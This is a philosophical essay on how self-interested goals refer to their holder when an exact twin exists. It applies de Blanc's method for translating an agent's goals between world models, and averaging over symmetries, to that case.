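The goal of being rich easily survives this. A still has the thought, it still comes from A's past, and A's hands will still take the money. The goal moves with him, and it would be odd to say that he now wants money for the man who used to sleep in his bed.

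His goals for other people are less straightforward. When he thinks "I want Emma to be safe", his memories are of the girl he raised, who is now on the other side of the universe. But he is looking at B's daughter, and he would say she is the girl he remembers. A mistakes two girls for one, the reverse of Ralph's mistake of taking one man for two.

Kripke's Cicero example suggests that when A says "Emma", he still refers to his own daughter, whatever he believes about the girl at breakfast. But if he looks up and thinks "this child", he is thinking about B's daughter. After ten more years of living with her, it would be hard to deny that "Emma" had come to refer to her. Kripke leaves open when a name's reference changes in this way.

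Strawson's framework also faces a difficulty, because people who use it must recognise the same things again after a gap in observation, such as sleep. Strawson argues that it makes no sense to doubt all such recognition, because a person can doubt a particular case only if he accepts that other cases succeed. But A can still be wrong in a particular case, as he is when he takes a matching girl for the same girl.

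If A learns of the swap, he can use a theory of reference to work out which child each of his thoughts was about, but I don't think it can settle which child he should protect. He can describe the choice in general terms, as one between the child he raised and the child he now lives with, and each description, applied to him, fits just one girl. The problem doesn't depend on haecceitism either, since a full qualitative history would include both journeys.

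### A written goal

Suppose each twin writes "Get more money for me" on a card before going to sleep, and someone shuffles the cards and gives one to each man. When people talk, the agent, place and time of the context normally go together. A card can be read by another person at another place and time, so we have to decide whose context gives "me" its reference.

If the card is a reminder, the reader adopts the goal as his own and "me" refers to him. The shuffle then makes no difference, because each man ends up with the goal he had the night before. If the card is a request to whoever finds it, "me" refers to the man who wrote it, so the request has a definite beneficiary. The reader cannot tell from the words or the handwriting which man that is, but someone who watched the cards being shuffled could tell him.

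Writing a name instead of "me" would not fix this, because the twins share a name. On Kripke's account, each written name still refers to one man through a history that goes back to his baptism, but the reader would have to trace that history to know which man is meant. It would be easier to pin the card to the intended man's coat and write "money for the wearer", so that the card's position points him out.

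### A map with a cross on it

Now suppose that the goal, unlike the card, has no writer. It is a cross on a complete map of the universe, with the instruction to give money to the man at the cross, and the map has no "you are here" mark. If the universe has the half-turn symmetry that Black needed, the map can be matched to it in two ways, one a half turn from the other. The map is perfectly accurate both ways, but the cross is at A's position in one and at B's in the other.

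The cross therefore picks out nobody until someone anchors the map by saying "this point on the map is here, and that edge is over there", which supplies Strawson's reference point and directions. A cross can also refer through its history. If the mapmaker stood beside A and drew the cross for him, it refers to him much as "Feynman" refers to Feynman, though a later reader might have no way to find this out. If she drew the map from a general description and never visited, the cross has no such history, and she is in the position of Black's defender, who wanted to name a sphere just by thinking of it.

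A man who carries this map can still act for himself without locating himself on it. He can reach for his own pocket and put a coin in it, even though he can't mark that pocket on the map. But if the money comes from a machine that requires map coordinates, he has to know which of the two matching points is his, and being able to reach his pocket doesn't help him work that out.

### Passing the goal to someone else

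Someone else can adopt A's goal if she has the right connection to him. Suppose A meets a trustee and asks her to make him rich. She can look at him and resolve to help that man. If she later forgets his face, her resolution still picks him out through their meeting. As Strawson says in a remark Bayne quotes, whatever we learn about is connected with our framework, "even if only through the occasion and method of our learning of it." A colleague can then adopt the same goal by meeting A or just by hearing about him from the trustee.

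A trustee who has met neither twin and has no such link to either is no better off than the engineer who was asked to heat Castor. She can work out that the universe contains two men who each want money for themselves. But she cannot state A's wish in a way that does not equally state B's, and each man's ability to point at himself gives her no reason to favour either. She cannot tell from "A is rich" whom to pay until somebody takes her to one of the men and says "this one".

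## Three readings of "my resources" when twins are swapped

A trustee who writes down "money for me" on someone's behalf has to replace "me" with something. She can use his name or a description, or she can mark the man himself. The choice of replacement can affect what a person wants even when he has no twin. Ferrante's *"Chooser Dependant" Preferences, and Attitudes de se* (2008) shows this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if his host put him in the most comfortable chair, but he may refuse to rush to it himself. Sen gave the guest different rankings of the chairs, depending on who chooses. Ferrante would rather keep one ranking and make the chooser part of each option it ranks.

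Ferrante imagines Sen as the guest, considering three sentences: "AS takes the chair", "the 1998 Nobel prize winner in economics takes the chair" and "I take the chair". Sen won that prize, so all three describe the same event. Ferrante still expects Sen to be happier with the sentence about the prize winner than with the one about "I", because he can want the prize winner, whoever that is, to have a good chair without wanting to grab it himself. In Lewis's terms, "I take the chair" expresses a property that Sen would have, whereas the sentence about the prize winner expresses a proposition. Ferrante's only evidence is his sense of how a polite guest would feel, and he is unsure how Sen would rank the "AS" sentence. But "my resources" can be read in the same three ways, and when the guest has a twin, the three readings no longer all refer to the same man.

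### What the swap does to each reading

Let *w* be an outcome, meaning a whole history of the universe, and let *s* be the swap that exchanges A and B along with everything around them. The swapped outcome is *sw*. Whatever A has in *w*, B has in *sw*, and the other way round. Here are the three readings of "my resources":

- By name, the value of *w* is A's wealth in *w*.
- By description, the value of *w* is the wealth of the one man who is *F*, where *F* is some qualitative property.
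- By centre, the value *u*(*w*, *c*) is the wealth in *w* of the marked person *c*.

Suppose that A finds gold in his garden in *w* and ends up with £900, while B finds nothing and has £100.

| Goal | Value of *w* | Value of *sw* |
|---|---|---|
| A's wealth | 900 | 100 |
| B's wealth | 100 | 900 |
| The wealth of the man who finds the gold | 900 | 900 |
| The wealth of the marked man, if the mark starts on A and moves with the swap | 900 | 900 |

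The swap turns the named goal into its rival, because A's wealth in *sw* is B's wealth in *w*. Someone who has the two outcomes but no labels for the men can't tell which of the first two rows is A's goal. The named reading also assumes that something besides A's qualitative role makes him A. The blog post *constituent vs world ontology* considers two duplicates, Bob1 and Bob2, and finds that we seem driven to say that one has a basic property of being Bob1 and the other a basic property of being Bob2. It finds this solution unsatisfying and concludes instead that the whole world is more fundamental than its parts.

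The description fails in a different way, because if *w* is symmetric, *F* fits both twins or neither. In that case no one is "the one man who is *F*", so the goal doesn't refer to anyone.

Descriptions also fail when the men's lives diverge. "The man who owes his brother four hundred pounds" may still fit both men, even though they now have different amounts of money. "The man who finds the gold" fits only one of them, but a goal defined by that description gives *w* and *sw* the same value. If A had that goal, his twin's luck would please him as much as his own.

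One could relax the demand that only one man be *F*. In 2006, a commenter on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog suggested letting a description fit several things in symmetric worlds, as long as those things do not differ from one another. "The wealth of whoever is *F*" then has a definite value in symmetric outcomes, where everyone who fits has the same amount, but not when one man has £900 and the other £100.

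The centred goal has the same value after the swap, *u*(*sw*, *sc*) = *u*(*w*, *c*), because *c*'s counterpart *sc* has in *sw* whatever *c* has in *w*. This requires the centre to move from *c* to *sc*. If it stays on A while the world is swapped, the value drops from 900 to 100, as it does for the named goal. Both twins can hold the same centred goal, but each gets a different named goal from it by taking himself as the centre.

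The reading by centre also has a gap. Daniel Nolan's *Selfless Desires* (2007) argues that theories like Lewis's can misrepresent many of our desires. Sadsack's wish not to exist is a likely example, since *u*(*w*, *c*) is undefined for an outcome in which *c* never exists.

### Why twins in a symmetric world do equally well

The invariance of the centred goal has a stronger consequence. Let *u* be any centred goal that depends only on the marked person's qualitative properties, including his relations to other things. It might concern his wealth, his health or how many people love him. If *w* is exactly symmetric, then

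*u*(*w*, A) = *u*(*sw*, *s*A) = *u*(*sw*, B) = *u*(*w*, B).

The first step holds because the swap preserves all qualitative properties. The second holds because the swap carries A to B, and the third because swapping the twins in a symmetric world gives back the same world. Both twins are therefore equally well off by any such goal.

The twins score equally even when their goals seem to set them against each other. Suppose each man wants to be richer than his twin by as much as possible. In a symmetric world, A is richer than B only if B is richer than A, so neither is richer and both score zero. The proof does not cover goals about a particular thing. If both twins want to live in Castor's house rather than Pollux's, and A lives there, A has what he wants and B does not. But this goal has the same problem as the goal that named A, because something must make one house Castor's.

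### One lopsided outcome or two

The table treats *w* and *sw* as two outcomes, as a haecceitist would. If they are one outcome described twice, the named goal gives that outcome both 900 and 100, which a utility function can't do. The centred goal works on either view because it gives 900 to the lucky man's position and 100 to the unlucky man's.

Treating the two swapped outcomes as one makes chance harder to describe. The philosopher Boris Kment equates the chance of an event with the measure of the open possibilities in which it happens, and he argues that people who reject haecceitism have too few possibilities for this. Suppose a fair random process will put gold in exactly one of the twins' gardens. A's chance of getting it should be one half. But if there is only one possible outcome, it has the whole measure, leaving none for the possibility that A gets nothing.

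Lewis suggested getting round this by allowing that some possibilities are not possible worlds. A single world with one lucky twin could contain two possibilities, being the lucky man and being the unlucky one. This fits the centred goal well, but I doubt it settles the question about chance. The chance that A finds gold seems to concern what will happen to A, not which man someone will turn out to be.

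### Where the twins can come into conflict

Twins with the same centred goal don't conflict over symmetric outcomes, since each gets whatever the other gets. They disagree only about asymmetric outcomes such as *w* and *sw*. In a universe that starts out symmetric, something has to produce such an outcome or give someone a reason to consider one.

Chance can break the symmetry between duplicates. *Random Duplicates* (2008), a short blog post, describes two matching spheres and an arrow that points straight up until an indeterministic process makes it fall towards one of them. In a deterministic world, the arrow could fall towards one sphere only if the initial state was already asymmetric, so the spheres would never have been perfect duplicates.

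The same holds for people. Let *T* be a deterministic law that turns the state of the universe at one moment into its state at the next. If the law treats the twins alike, swapping them and then applying *T* gives the same result as applying *T* and then swapping them, so *sT*(*w*) = *T*(*sw*), where *w* now stands for a momentary state. If *w* is symmetric, then *sw* = *w*, so *sT*(*w*) = *T*(*w*), and the next state is symmetric too, as is every later state by the same argument. A man can therefore never get ahead of his twin. If he tries to rob his twin, his twin tries to rob him too, and each gains exactly as much as he loses.

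When symmetric laws involve chance, the twins can end up with different resources, but they have the same expected utility. The laws give *w* and *sw* the same probability, and *u*(*w*, A) equals *u*(*sw*, B), so the terms in A's expected utility match those in B's one for one. If gold is equally likely to turn up in either garden, each man expects (900 + 100) / 2 = £500. They still hope for different results, and each could benefit from bribing whoever runs the draw.

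A designer who acts from outside the universe can also create a lopsided outcome. Like the engineer whose machine was to heat Castor, she can choose between *w* and *sw* without waiting for chance. If she has adopted the goal "my resources", *w* is worth 900 with the mark on A and 100 with the mark on B, but her model has no mark, so it doesn't determine which value applies. The twins don't have this problem when they act for themselves, because each man's own position supplies the mark.

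Lopsided outcomes can matter even if they will never happen. A utility function ranks merely possible outcomes as well as actual ones, so the man has preferences about *w* and *sw* even in a deterministic universe that will never produce either. This does him no harm, but anyone translating his goal into a new world model has to assign a utility to both outcomes, and if the new model includes chance, those utilities could affect what people do.

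Doubt about whether the world is symmetric also causes trouble, mostly for the reading by description. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he has an exact twin. In the other 99 per cent of cases, his name, his description and the mark all lead to the same person, and the readings agree. But if he holds his goal by description, his expected utility is 0.99 times some number plus 0.01 times an undefined value, so the total is undefined too. A slight suspicion that he has a twin would leave him unable to compare any two actions. He could decide that outcomes in which the description fails are worth zero. He would then act as if he had no twin, which seems harmless while he is unsure. But if he became certain that he had one, every outcome would be worth zero and he would no longer care what happened to him.

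### Selfishness as an ontological crisis

Wei Dai, who proposed the case of the hundred simulations, has argued that selfishness is problematic even without a twin. He thinks the problem is a human version of the ontological crisis that de Blanc described in artificial agents. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and whose goal is defined in terms of ordinary objects like coins. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal no longer has any inputs. In the models people use every day, Dai says, the world consists of the self, other people and dumb matter, and a person can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. Physics has no such label, so an AI that modelled the world as microscopic particles would need to inherit or learn a detailed description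 of itself before it could be selfish.

On Dai's account, people do not crash as the robot did because they keep their everyday model and consult physics when it is useful, rather than replacing the model. He doubts that this will go on working if people can have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds, and he thinks there may be no principled way to translate our goals. The twins make his problem worse because, even if the AI had a complete description of itself, that description would also fit its duplicate.

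Several people who replied to Dai were less worried. One said that learning apples are made of atoms had not made them any harder to eat. Another saw no crisis in everyday moral life, and Dai answered that people mostly don't have to deal with the problem yet but eventually will. A third thought the difficulty was too many possible translations rather than too few. The twin case supports this view, since "A's wealth" and "B's wealth" are equally good translations of "my wealth".

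A more ambitious reply was that our goals already apply to the physical world. The world determines the picture in a person's head, and the person judges by that picture. Combining the two steps gives a rule that goes straight from the world to a judgement, so nothing is lost when physics changes. Dai asked what process could take an arbitrary state of the world and produce his picture of it, which is a hard question even without twins. The twins' universe contains two heads, each with a picture in which a different man is labelled "self", so the combined rule also needs to be given the head to start from. This makes it a centred goal, *u*(*w*, *c*), rather than a ranking of worlds.

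Dai's earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?*, considers how an agent could be selfish. An agent could value its own perceptions, as AIXI does. It could have a fixed goal about the world that includes a detailed description of itself, though Dai points out that humans aren't born with such a description. Or it could begin by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

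In the twin universe, A and B make the same observations until gold appears in one of their gardens. Until then, an agent of this last kind would care about his twin as much as himself. The night before, he would not object to a contract that split the gold equally, but the twin who got the gold would want to break the contract the next morning. Dai objects that such agents would want to change their values if they could, a problem that arises again when people can be copied.

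One commenter on the earlier post argued that pointing at oneself doesn't require a description. A computer can store a number that gives the position in a file where some data begins. On another computer with different files, the same number leads to different data, but if someone moves the whole computer, the number still leads to the same data. In the same way, a person's goal can be about him because it is in his brain. This fits the swapped sleepers, whose wish to be rich moved with them.

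But the explanation works only if the goal is inside the person it is about. Another commenter asked what happens if the agent is in that person's backpack or works for him over the internet. An agent in the backpack might still identify him as the man carrying it. An agent working over the internet needs an address for him, and if that address is a general description, it also fits his twin on the far side of the universe.

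## Averaging a goal over the symmetries of a world model

An agent that works for one of the twins from a distance may have a complete model of the universe that doesn't distinguish him from the other, but it still has to score every outcome. De Blanc's paper on ontological crises offers a method for agents in roughly this position. The agent has a goal defined in an old model and has adopted a new one. It works out which states of the two models correspond and uses this to translate the goal into the new model. The method uses only the structure of the two models, so the twins are a hard case for it.

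### Matching two models by their predictions

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, a model takes in an action, moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and outputs a sensor reading with probabilities that depend on the new state. The tables *T*, one for each action, list the transition probabilities, and the table *R* lists the reading probabilities. The old model's tables have the subscript 0 and the new model's have the subscript 1. Actions and readings keep their names when the model changes, because de Blanc treats them as fixed features of the agent's body.

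A map *f* assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is the expected utility under this distribution. If *f* sends a new state to an old state worth 1 with probability 0.7, and otherwise to one worth 0, the new state is worth 0.7. A second map, *g*, goes from the old model to the new one.

De Blanc wants *f* and *g* to let each model simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent can take a detour. It translates its state into the old model with *f*, applies the action there, and translates the result back with *g*. The detour should give nearly the same probabilities as the new model's own table. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the model's own distribution and *q* is the one that the detour gives.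 It is zero if the two are the same and infinite if *q* rules out something that *p* allows. The method looks for the maps with the lowest total score, which adds up these terms:

- for each action, *D*(*T*₁ ‖ *gT*₀*f*) and *D*(*T*₀ ‖ *fT*₁*g*), which compare predictions of the next state;
- *D*(*R*₁ ‖ *R*₀*f*) and *D*(*R*₀ ‖ *R*₁*g*), which compare predictions of the sensor reading.

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in the sensor terms, which makes the tables the wrong size, but the surrounding text describes the version above.)

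De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. Or perhaps, "stretching plausibility a bit", it should stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it expected.

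De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. In ten runs it found several solutions that no small change could improve. The best one matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, and the locations next to the ends to the two inner locations. It split the middle location almost evenly between those two. The right end therefore got a utility of 1 and everywhere else got 0, as intuition suggests. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the ends, but the middle location comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time.

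In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it needs too much computation for large models. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm before solving the philosophical problems. Another saw no reason to use the Kullback-Leibler divergence in particular. A different measure would give different compromises in the corridor but would not help with the twins.

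### Two requirements that conflict

De Blanc wants the map to depend on structure, not on labels, and to be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. No rule can meet both requirements when the old model has a symmetry other than the identity, which leaves everything in place.

Suppose a rule returns the map *f*, and let *s* be a symmetry of the old model. If we relabel the old model's states using *s*, its tables stay the same because *s* is a symmetry, so the rule has the same input and must return *f* again. But if labels make no difference, the rule should still match the same states as before, and in the new labels that matching is *f* followed by *s*, or *sf*. Therefore *sf* = *f*. If *f* is an isomorphism, we can cancel it, so *s* is the identity.

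The corridor avoids this problem because it has no other symmetry. Reflecting it would swap moves to the left with moves to the right, but those actions have fixed names, so the reflection is not a symmetry. If the agent could only step in a random direction and could see only whether it was at an end, the reflection would be a symmetry, and a rule based on structure could not determine which end the agent used to want.

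The smallest example of the conflict has two states. The agent can "stay" or "flip" to the other state, and its sensor always gives the same reading. Its utility is 1 for the first state and 0 for the second. The new model has the same structure. There are three maps to consider, and *g* equals *f* in each.

| Map | Translated goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Swap | (0, 1) | 0 |
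| Even mixture of the two | (½, ½) | 8 ln 2 ≈ 5.55 |

The identity and the swap both predict perfectly but give opposite goals. The even mixture is the only map that satisfies *sf* = *f*, since each new state has to correspond equally to both old ones, but it predicts badly. After "stay" or "flip", the model assigns probability one to a single next state, while translating through the mixture gives each state a probability of one half, which adds a penalty of ln 2. This happens for each combination of two starting states, two actions and two directions of translation, so the total penalty is 8 ln 2. The sensor terms add nothing, because the reading never changes.

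Any score that depends only on structure gives the identity and the swap the same value, so switching to another such score would not break the tie. De Blanc's program would presumably end up at one of them, depending on its random starting point.

Something similar happened in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021), where one simulated body learned from a recording of another. The program works out for itself which states of the two bodies correspond, by comparing the distances between states within each body's behaviour. It then rewards the learner for reproducing the teacher's pattern of distances. Given a recording of a running cheetah, a two-legged walker learned to move forwards or backwards, depending on the random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices. Both gaits fitted the pattern equally well, but the task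 required only one of them. When the learner's maze was a mirror image of the teacher's, the ambiguity did no harm, because every behaviour that fitted the pattern also solved the maze.

A small asymmetry between the states can change their values abruptly. Suppose the sensor in the two-state example beeps with probability 0.51 in the first state and 0.49 in the second, in both models. The identity still scores 0, while the swap scores about 0.003, so de Blanc's method chooses the identity and the first state is worth 1, even though the agent would need thousands of readings to notice the difference. If both probabilities are exactly 0.5, a rule based on structure has to make each state worth ½. De Blanc's third requirement, that nearly isomorphic models should get something close to an isomorphism, also fails. If the old model beeps half the time in both states and the new one has the slight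 bias, the models are nearly isomorphic, but the rule must still return the even mixture.

Engineers know a general version of this result from equivariant neural networks, which they build so that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) restates a lemma that the output of such a network is always at least as symmetric as its input. In the paper's example, the network has to find the lowest point of the curve *x*⁴ − 2*x*² + 1, which is symmetric about zero and has two lowest points, at 1 and −1. The network would return their average, 0, which is the top of the hump between them.

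### The average over an orbit

Averaging two goals gives another possible goal, even though averaging two good maps can give a bad map. The orbit average of a utility function *U* gives each outcome *w* the mean of *U*(*sw*) over all the symmetries *s* of the model. Because the utility of a mixture is its expected utility, this is the same as translating *U* with an equal mixture of all the isomorphisms. For example, suppose *U* is 1 if a coin is on one particular corner of a plain square and 0 otherwise. Two of the square's eight symmetries move any given corner to that one, so the orbit average gives a coin on any corner a utility of 2/8, or ¼.

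The orbit average has four properties that make it attractive.

- It is symmetric. Applying a symmetry to *w* only changes the order in which the same utilities enter the mean.
- It is linear. The average of *U* + *V* is the average of *U* plus the average of *V*, and doubling *U* doubles its average.
- It leaves a symmetric goal alone, because all the utilities in the mean are then equal.
- It agrees with *U* about every fully symmetric outcome, because *sw* is then the same outcome as *w* for every *s*.

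Taking the orbit average is also the only linear rule that leaves symmetric goals unchanged and does not depend on labels, meaning that it gives the same result for a goal *U* and every swapped version of *U*. Because such a rule is linear, it must also give that result for the mean of these versions, which is the orbit average. The orbit average is symmetric, so the rule leaves it unchanged, and the result must be the orbit average itself.

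Mathematicians call this operation the Reynolds operator. It works for any finite set of symmetries and for some infinite ones, such as the rotations of a sphere, but not for the shifts of a universe that repeats forever. According to *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026), averaging a function gives the closest symmetric function to it in mean squared difference, provided that the input probabilities respect the symmetry. That paper is about correcting models that should have learned a symmetric law. If the true law is symmetric, averaging can't increase the expected error, and it reduces the error of any model that has picked up an asymmetry. This argument doesn't apply to the man who wants to be rich, because he didn't acquire his preference for himself by mistake.

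### Coins for two twins

Suppose A has *a* coins and B has *b*, and we write the outcome as (*a*, *b*). If A's goal is *a*, √*a*, *a*² or *a* − *b*, he prefers (3, 1) to (2, 2) and (2, 2) to (1, 3). The swap exchanges (1, 3) and (3, 1), so the orbit average gives each the mean of their utilities.

| A's goal | Average at (1, 3) | Average at (2, 2) | Which the averaged goal favours |
|---|---|---|---|
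| *a* | (1 + 3)/2 = 2 | 2 | Neither |
| √*a* | (1 + 1.73)/2 ≈ 1.37 | 1.41 | (2, 2) |
| *a*² | (1 + 9)/2 = 5 | 4 | (1, 3) |
| *a* − *b* | (−2 + 2)/2 = 0 | 0 | Neither, whatever the outcomes |

Averaging turns four goals that rank these outcomes in the same way into one that is indifferent to equality, one that favours it, one that favours inequality, and one that is indifferent to everything. The results differ because utilities also describe a person's attitude to risk. With the goal √*a*, A would take two coins for certain over an even chance of one or three. With *a*² he would take the gamble, and with *a* he would be indifferent. Averaging treats the two positions in an unequal outcome like the two results of a gamble, so if A dislikes risk, his averaged goal favours equality.

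The table also shows what averaging removes. Any goal is the sum of its orbit average and a remainder whose own average is zero, a fact that *DAVE* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of image models, uses for a different purpose. For the goal *a*, the split is

*a* = (*a* + *b*)/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

A's goal, *a*, is half of the total wealth plus half of A's lead over his twin. B's goal, *b*, is half of the total wealth minus half of A's lead. Averaging keeps the part the twins share and cancels the part they would fight over. The goal *a* − *b* consists entirely of the part they would fight over, so it averages to zero.

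A goal that vanishes in this way also appears in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which analyses what people's judgements of an AI system can reveal about what they want. In one example, a human evaluator's beliefs are symmetric between two situations, so a reward of 1 in one and −1 in the other cancels out for every observation the evaluator could make. The reward therefore can't be inferred from judgements based on those observations, just as the twins' rivalry couldn't be inferred from a record of their shared preferences.

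### Whether the average is still selfish

The best argument that averaging preserves A's goal is that it often makes no difference to his choices. A gamble is symmetric if each outcome has the same probability as the outcome with the twins swapped. Replacing the utilities of each such pair with their mean therefore leaves the gamble's expected utility unchanged. For example, if the twins are equally likely to find the gold that leaves its finder with £900 and the other twin with £100, A expects £500 under his own goal, and the averaged goal values both results at £500. If A only ever chose between symmetric gambles, averaging his goal would never change what he did.

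Averaging his goal would change what he does as soon as he had, by chance, an opportunity that his twin lacked. Suppose each twin has two coins, and A alone gets the chance to take one of B's. If his goal is *a*, he takes it. With the average of *a*, he doesn't care which of them has the coin, and with the average of √*a*, he leaves it where it is. With the average of *a*, he would also give up one of his coins if that gave his twin two more, since the average is 2.5 when he has one coin and his twin has four, but 2 when each has two.

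Spite gives a stranger result. If A cares only that B should be poor, his goal is −*b*, and the average is −(*a* + *b*)/2. With the averaged goal, A wants to be poor himself as much as he wants B to be poor, though he was originally indifferent to his own wealth. The averaged goal must still rank (0, 0) above (3, 3), as the original did, but the original did so only because B is poorer in (0, 0).

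These examples count heavily against the claim that averaging preserves a selfish goal. Averaging produces an impartial goal, meaning one that gives the two positions equal weight. An impartial goal need not be kind, as the versions that favour inequality and poverty show. A selfish man might still choose to become impartial if his twin did the same, although his goal would then no longer be selfish. With the goal √*a*, he expects (30 + 10)/2 = 20 from the gold, whereas two impartial men would share it equally and each have √500 ≈ 22.4, which gives him a selfish reason to change.

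Averaging a selfish goal makes it fit the unmarked model by discarding A's desire for the finder's position. Someone could object that there was never a selfish goal to preserve, because "only A is rich" and "only B is rich" describe the same situation. But A can want the finder's position even if there is only one outcome. This holds whichever side is right in a similar debate among philosophers of physics about symmetric models. *The Epistemology of Equivalence* (Ehrenfels 2025) adopts an earlier writer's distinction between interpretationalists and motivationalists. Interpretationalists think we may always treat two models as equivalent if a symmetry relates them and no observation could distinguish them. Motivationalists think we first need a coherent account of what both models describe.

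### Averaging and not knowing

One defence of averaging keeps A's original goal, *a*. Suppose a trustee has this goal and thinks the two men are equally likely to be A. Her expected utility for any outcome is then the orbit average. On this reading, she is still acting only for A, and maximising the average is the best she can do for him without knowing which man he is.

But an uncertain trustee and an impartial one value information differently. Suppose the trustee has four coins to distribute, and a guide offers to take her to A for a fee that comes out of the four. If she stays, A's expected share is two coins however she divides them. If she pays the guide *c* coins, A gets 4 − *c*. If she cares about A and doesn't know which man he is, she should pay any fee below two coins. If the average itself has become her goal, she shouldn't pay anything, because it makes no difference to her which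 man is A and the fee reduces the total.

This suggests that an agent that has to translate a goal into a symmetric model should keep all the rival translations, with equal probabilities, instead of storing only their average. In the two-state example, these are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Until something distinguishes the states, the agent will choose exactly as it would with the averaged goal. If something ever does, the agent can go back to pursuing the original goal. The only drawback is having to remember more than one goal, which could matter if the model has a great many symmetries.

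### Drawing lots, and the best or worst case

The agent could instead pick one of the isomorphisms at random and stick to it. Each isomorphism is equally likely, so the procedure doesn't depend on labels, and the agent ends up with a goal as partial as the one it started with. Xie and Smidt do something similar for neural networks by feeding the network an extra object, drawn at random from a set they construct from the symmetry, so that it can choose one of several equally good answers. Together, the answers for all the objects in the set are still symmetric.

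Whether drawing lots makes sense depends on why the answer isn't unique. In a section of the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), Lawrence, Xie and Smidt distinguish two ways of looking at a symmetric input that calls for a less symmetric output. Either information is missing, or all the less symmetric outputs are equally valid. For example, a cooling magnet can magnetise in any direction, and all directions are equally good. Likewise, if someone wants a coin on any one corner of the square, all four corners are equally good. But A had a particular man in mind, so in his case information is missing, and drawing lots replaces it with a guess.

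The guess can also lower expected utility. Suppose the trustee has four coins and the goal √*a*. If she draws lots, she gives all four coins to the man she draws, so A's expected utility is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. An equal split would give him √2 ≈ 1.41. Drawing lots can never beat maximising the average, because the averaged value of whichever outcome it leads to is at most the maximum.

If several trustees act for A, drawing lots separately is worse still, because two trustees will draw different men half the time. Researchers who train programs to cooperate have studied this kind of failure. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) discusses a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get nothing unless they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.9. If the players have no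 shared labels for the levers, nothing distinguishes the nine, and players who choose among them at random match one time in nine. They do better by pulling the 0.9 lever, which both can identify by its different reward.

An earlier algorithm, other-play, finds that lever by training each player to do well when random symmetries scramble the players' choices. Treutlein and colleagues prove that it can still fail, because several incompatible strategies may be equally good on average. A tie-breaking rule solves their formal version of the problem, but they conclude that the formal version must be wrong, since the research was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking. The trustees could likewise agree in advance on how to choose between the twins, but they would need a shared way of referring to one twin.

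Another option is to give each outcome the highest utility in its orbit, or the lowest. These rules depend only on how a goal ranks outcomes, so *a*, √*a* and *a*² give the same ranking. This is an improvement for someone worried that the averaged goal depends on attitudes to risk. Using the highest utility ranks (1, 3) above (2, 2), and using the lowest ranks it below.

However, both rules can go against what both twins want. Suppose each man's goal is to get as many coins as he can for himself, and the choice is between 1.5 coins each for certain and a fair draw between (1, 3) and (3, 1). Each man expects two coins from the draw, so he prefers it. The lowest-utility rule values both results of the draw at 1, so it ranks the certain 1.5 higher. If the certain amount is 2.5 coins each instead, both men prefer it, but the highest-utility rule values the draw at 3 and ranks the draw higher.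 Averaging matches the twins' preferences in both cases. The highest-utility rule is worse still with pain, because it would treat an outcome in which one twin is in agony and the other is well as if nobody suffered.

### Marking the agent

Averaging, drawing lots and looking for the best or worst case all work with a model in which nothing picks out A. The alternative is to add a mark to the model, a property that only the agent has, and to require every isomorphism to send the marked thing to the marked thing. Like red paint on a corner, the mark removes every symmetry that moves it. If the only symmetries of the twins' world are the identity and the swap, only the identity is left. The average is then the goal itself, so the translation leaves A's goal unchanged.

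Marking one person in a model can leave other symmetries in place. Suppose a model contains four matching people at a square table and records only who sits next to whom. If one of them marks himself, a reflection still exchanges his two neighbours. The translation preserves his goals for himself, but if he wants one particular neighbour to be happy, it gives each neighbour half of that concern. He could mark that neighbour as well. In general, a model needs enough marks that no remaining symmetry moves anyone the goal is about.

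The harder part is that the mark must also be in the right place in the new model. If the new model has no mark, there are two ways to add one, one for each twin. The two marked models are isomorphic, so a score based on structure is the same for both, and translating the goal now depends on placing the mark. Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of learning world models that include the learner "naturalized induction". A learner with an exact duplicate could solve most of that problem by finding out that the world contains two agents like itself, and still not know which one to mark.

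Evidence from outside the structure can help. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, consider all the maps that preserve the relevant structure between two decision problems, such as a human's and a robot's. If both have demonstrations of the same task, a suitable map has to fit that task as well, so each extra shared task can rule out more maps. A demonstration of which way is forward might have resolved the ambiguity for the walker. For the twins, a shared task that treats both men alike can't rule out the swap. A recording of someone handing a coin to A, in both models, would rule it out, but whoever made the recordings would have to know which man was A in each.

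Later work on translating concepts describes more precisely how far observations can help. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* assumes a capable model whose internal features a linear map can turn into the human's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that a translation exists. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must be such that, once its value is known, neither observable gives any more information about the other. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable, whatever it is, determines the value of hers.

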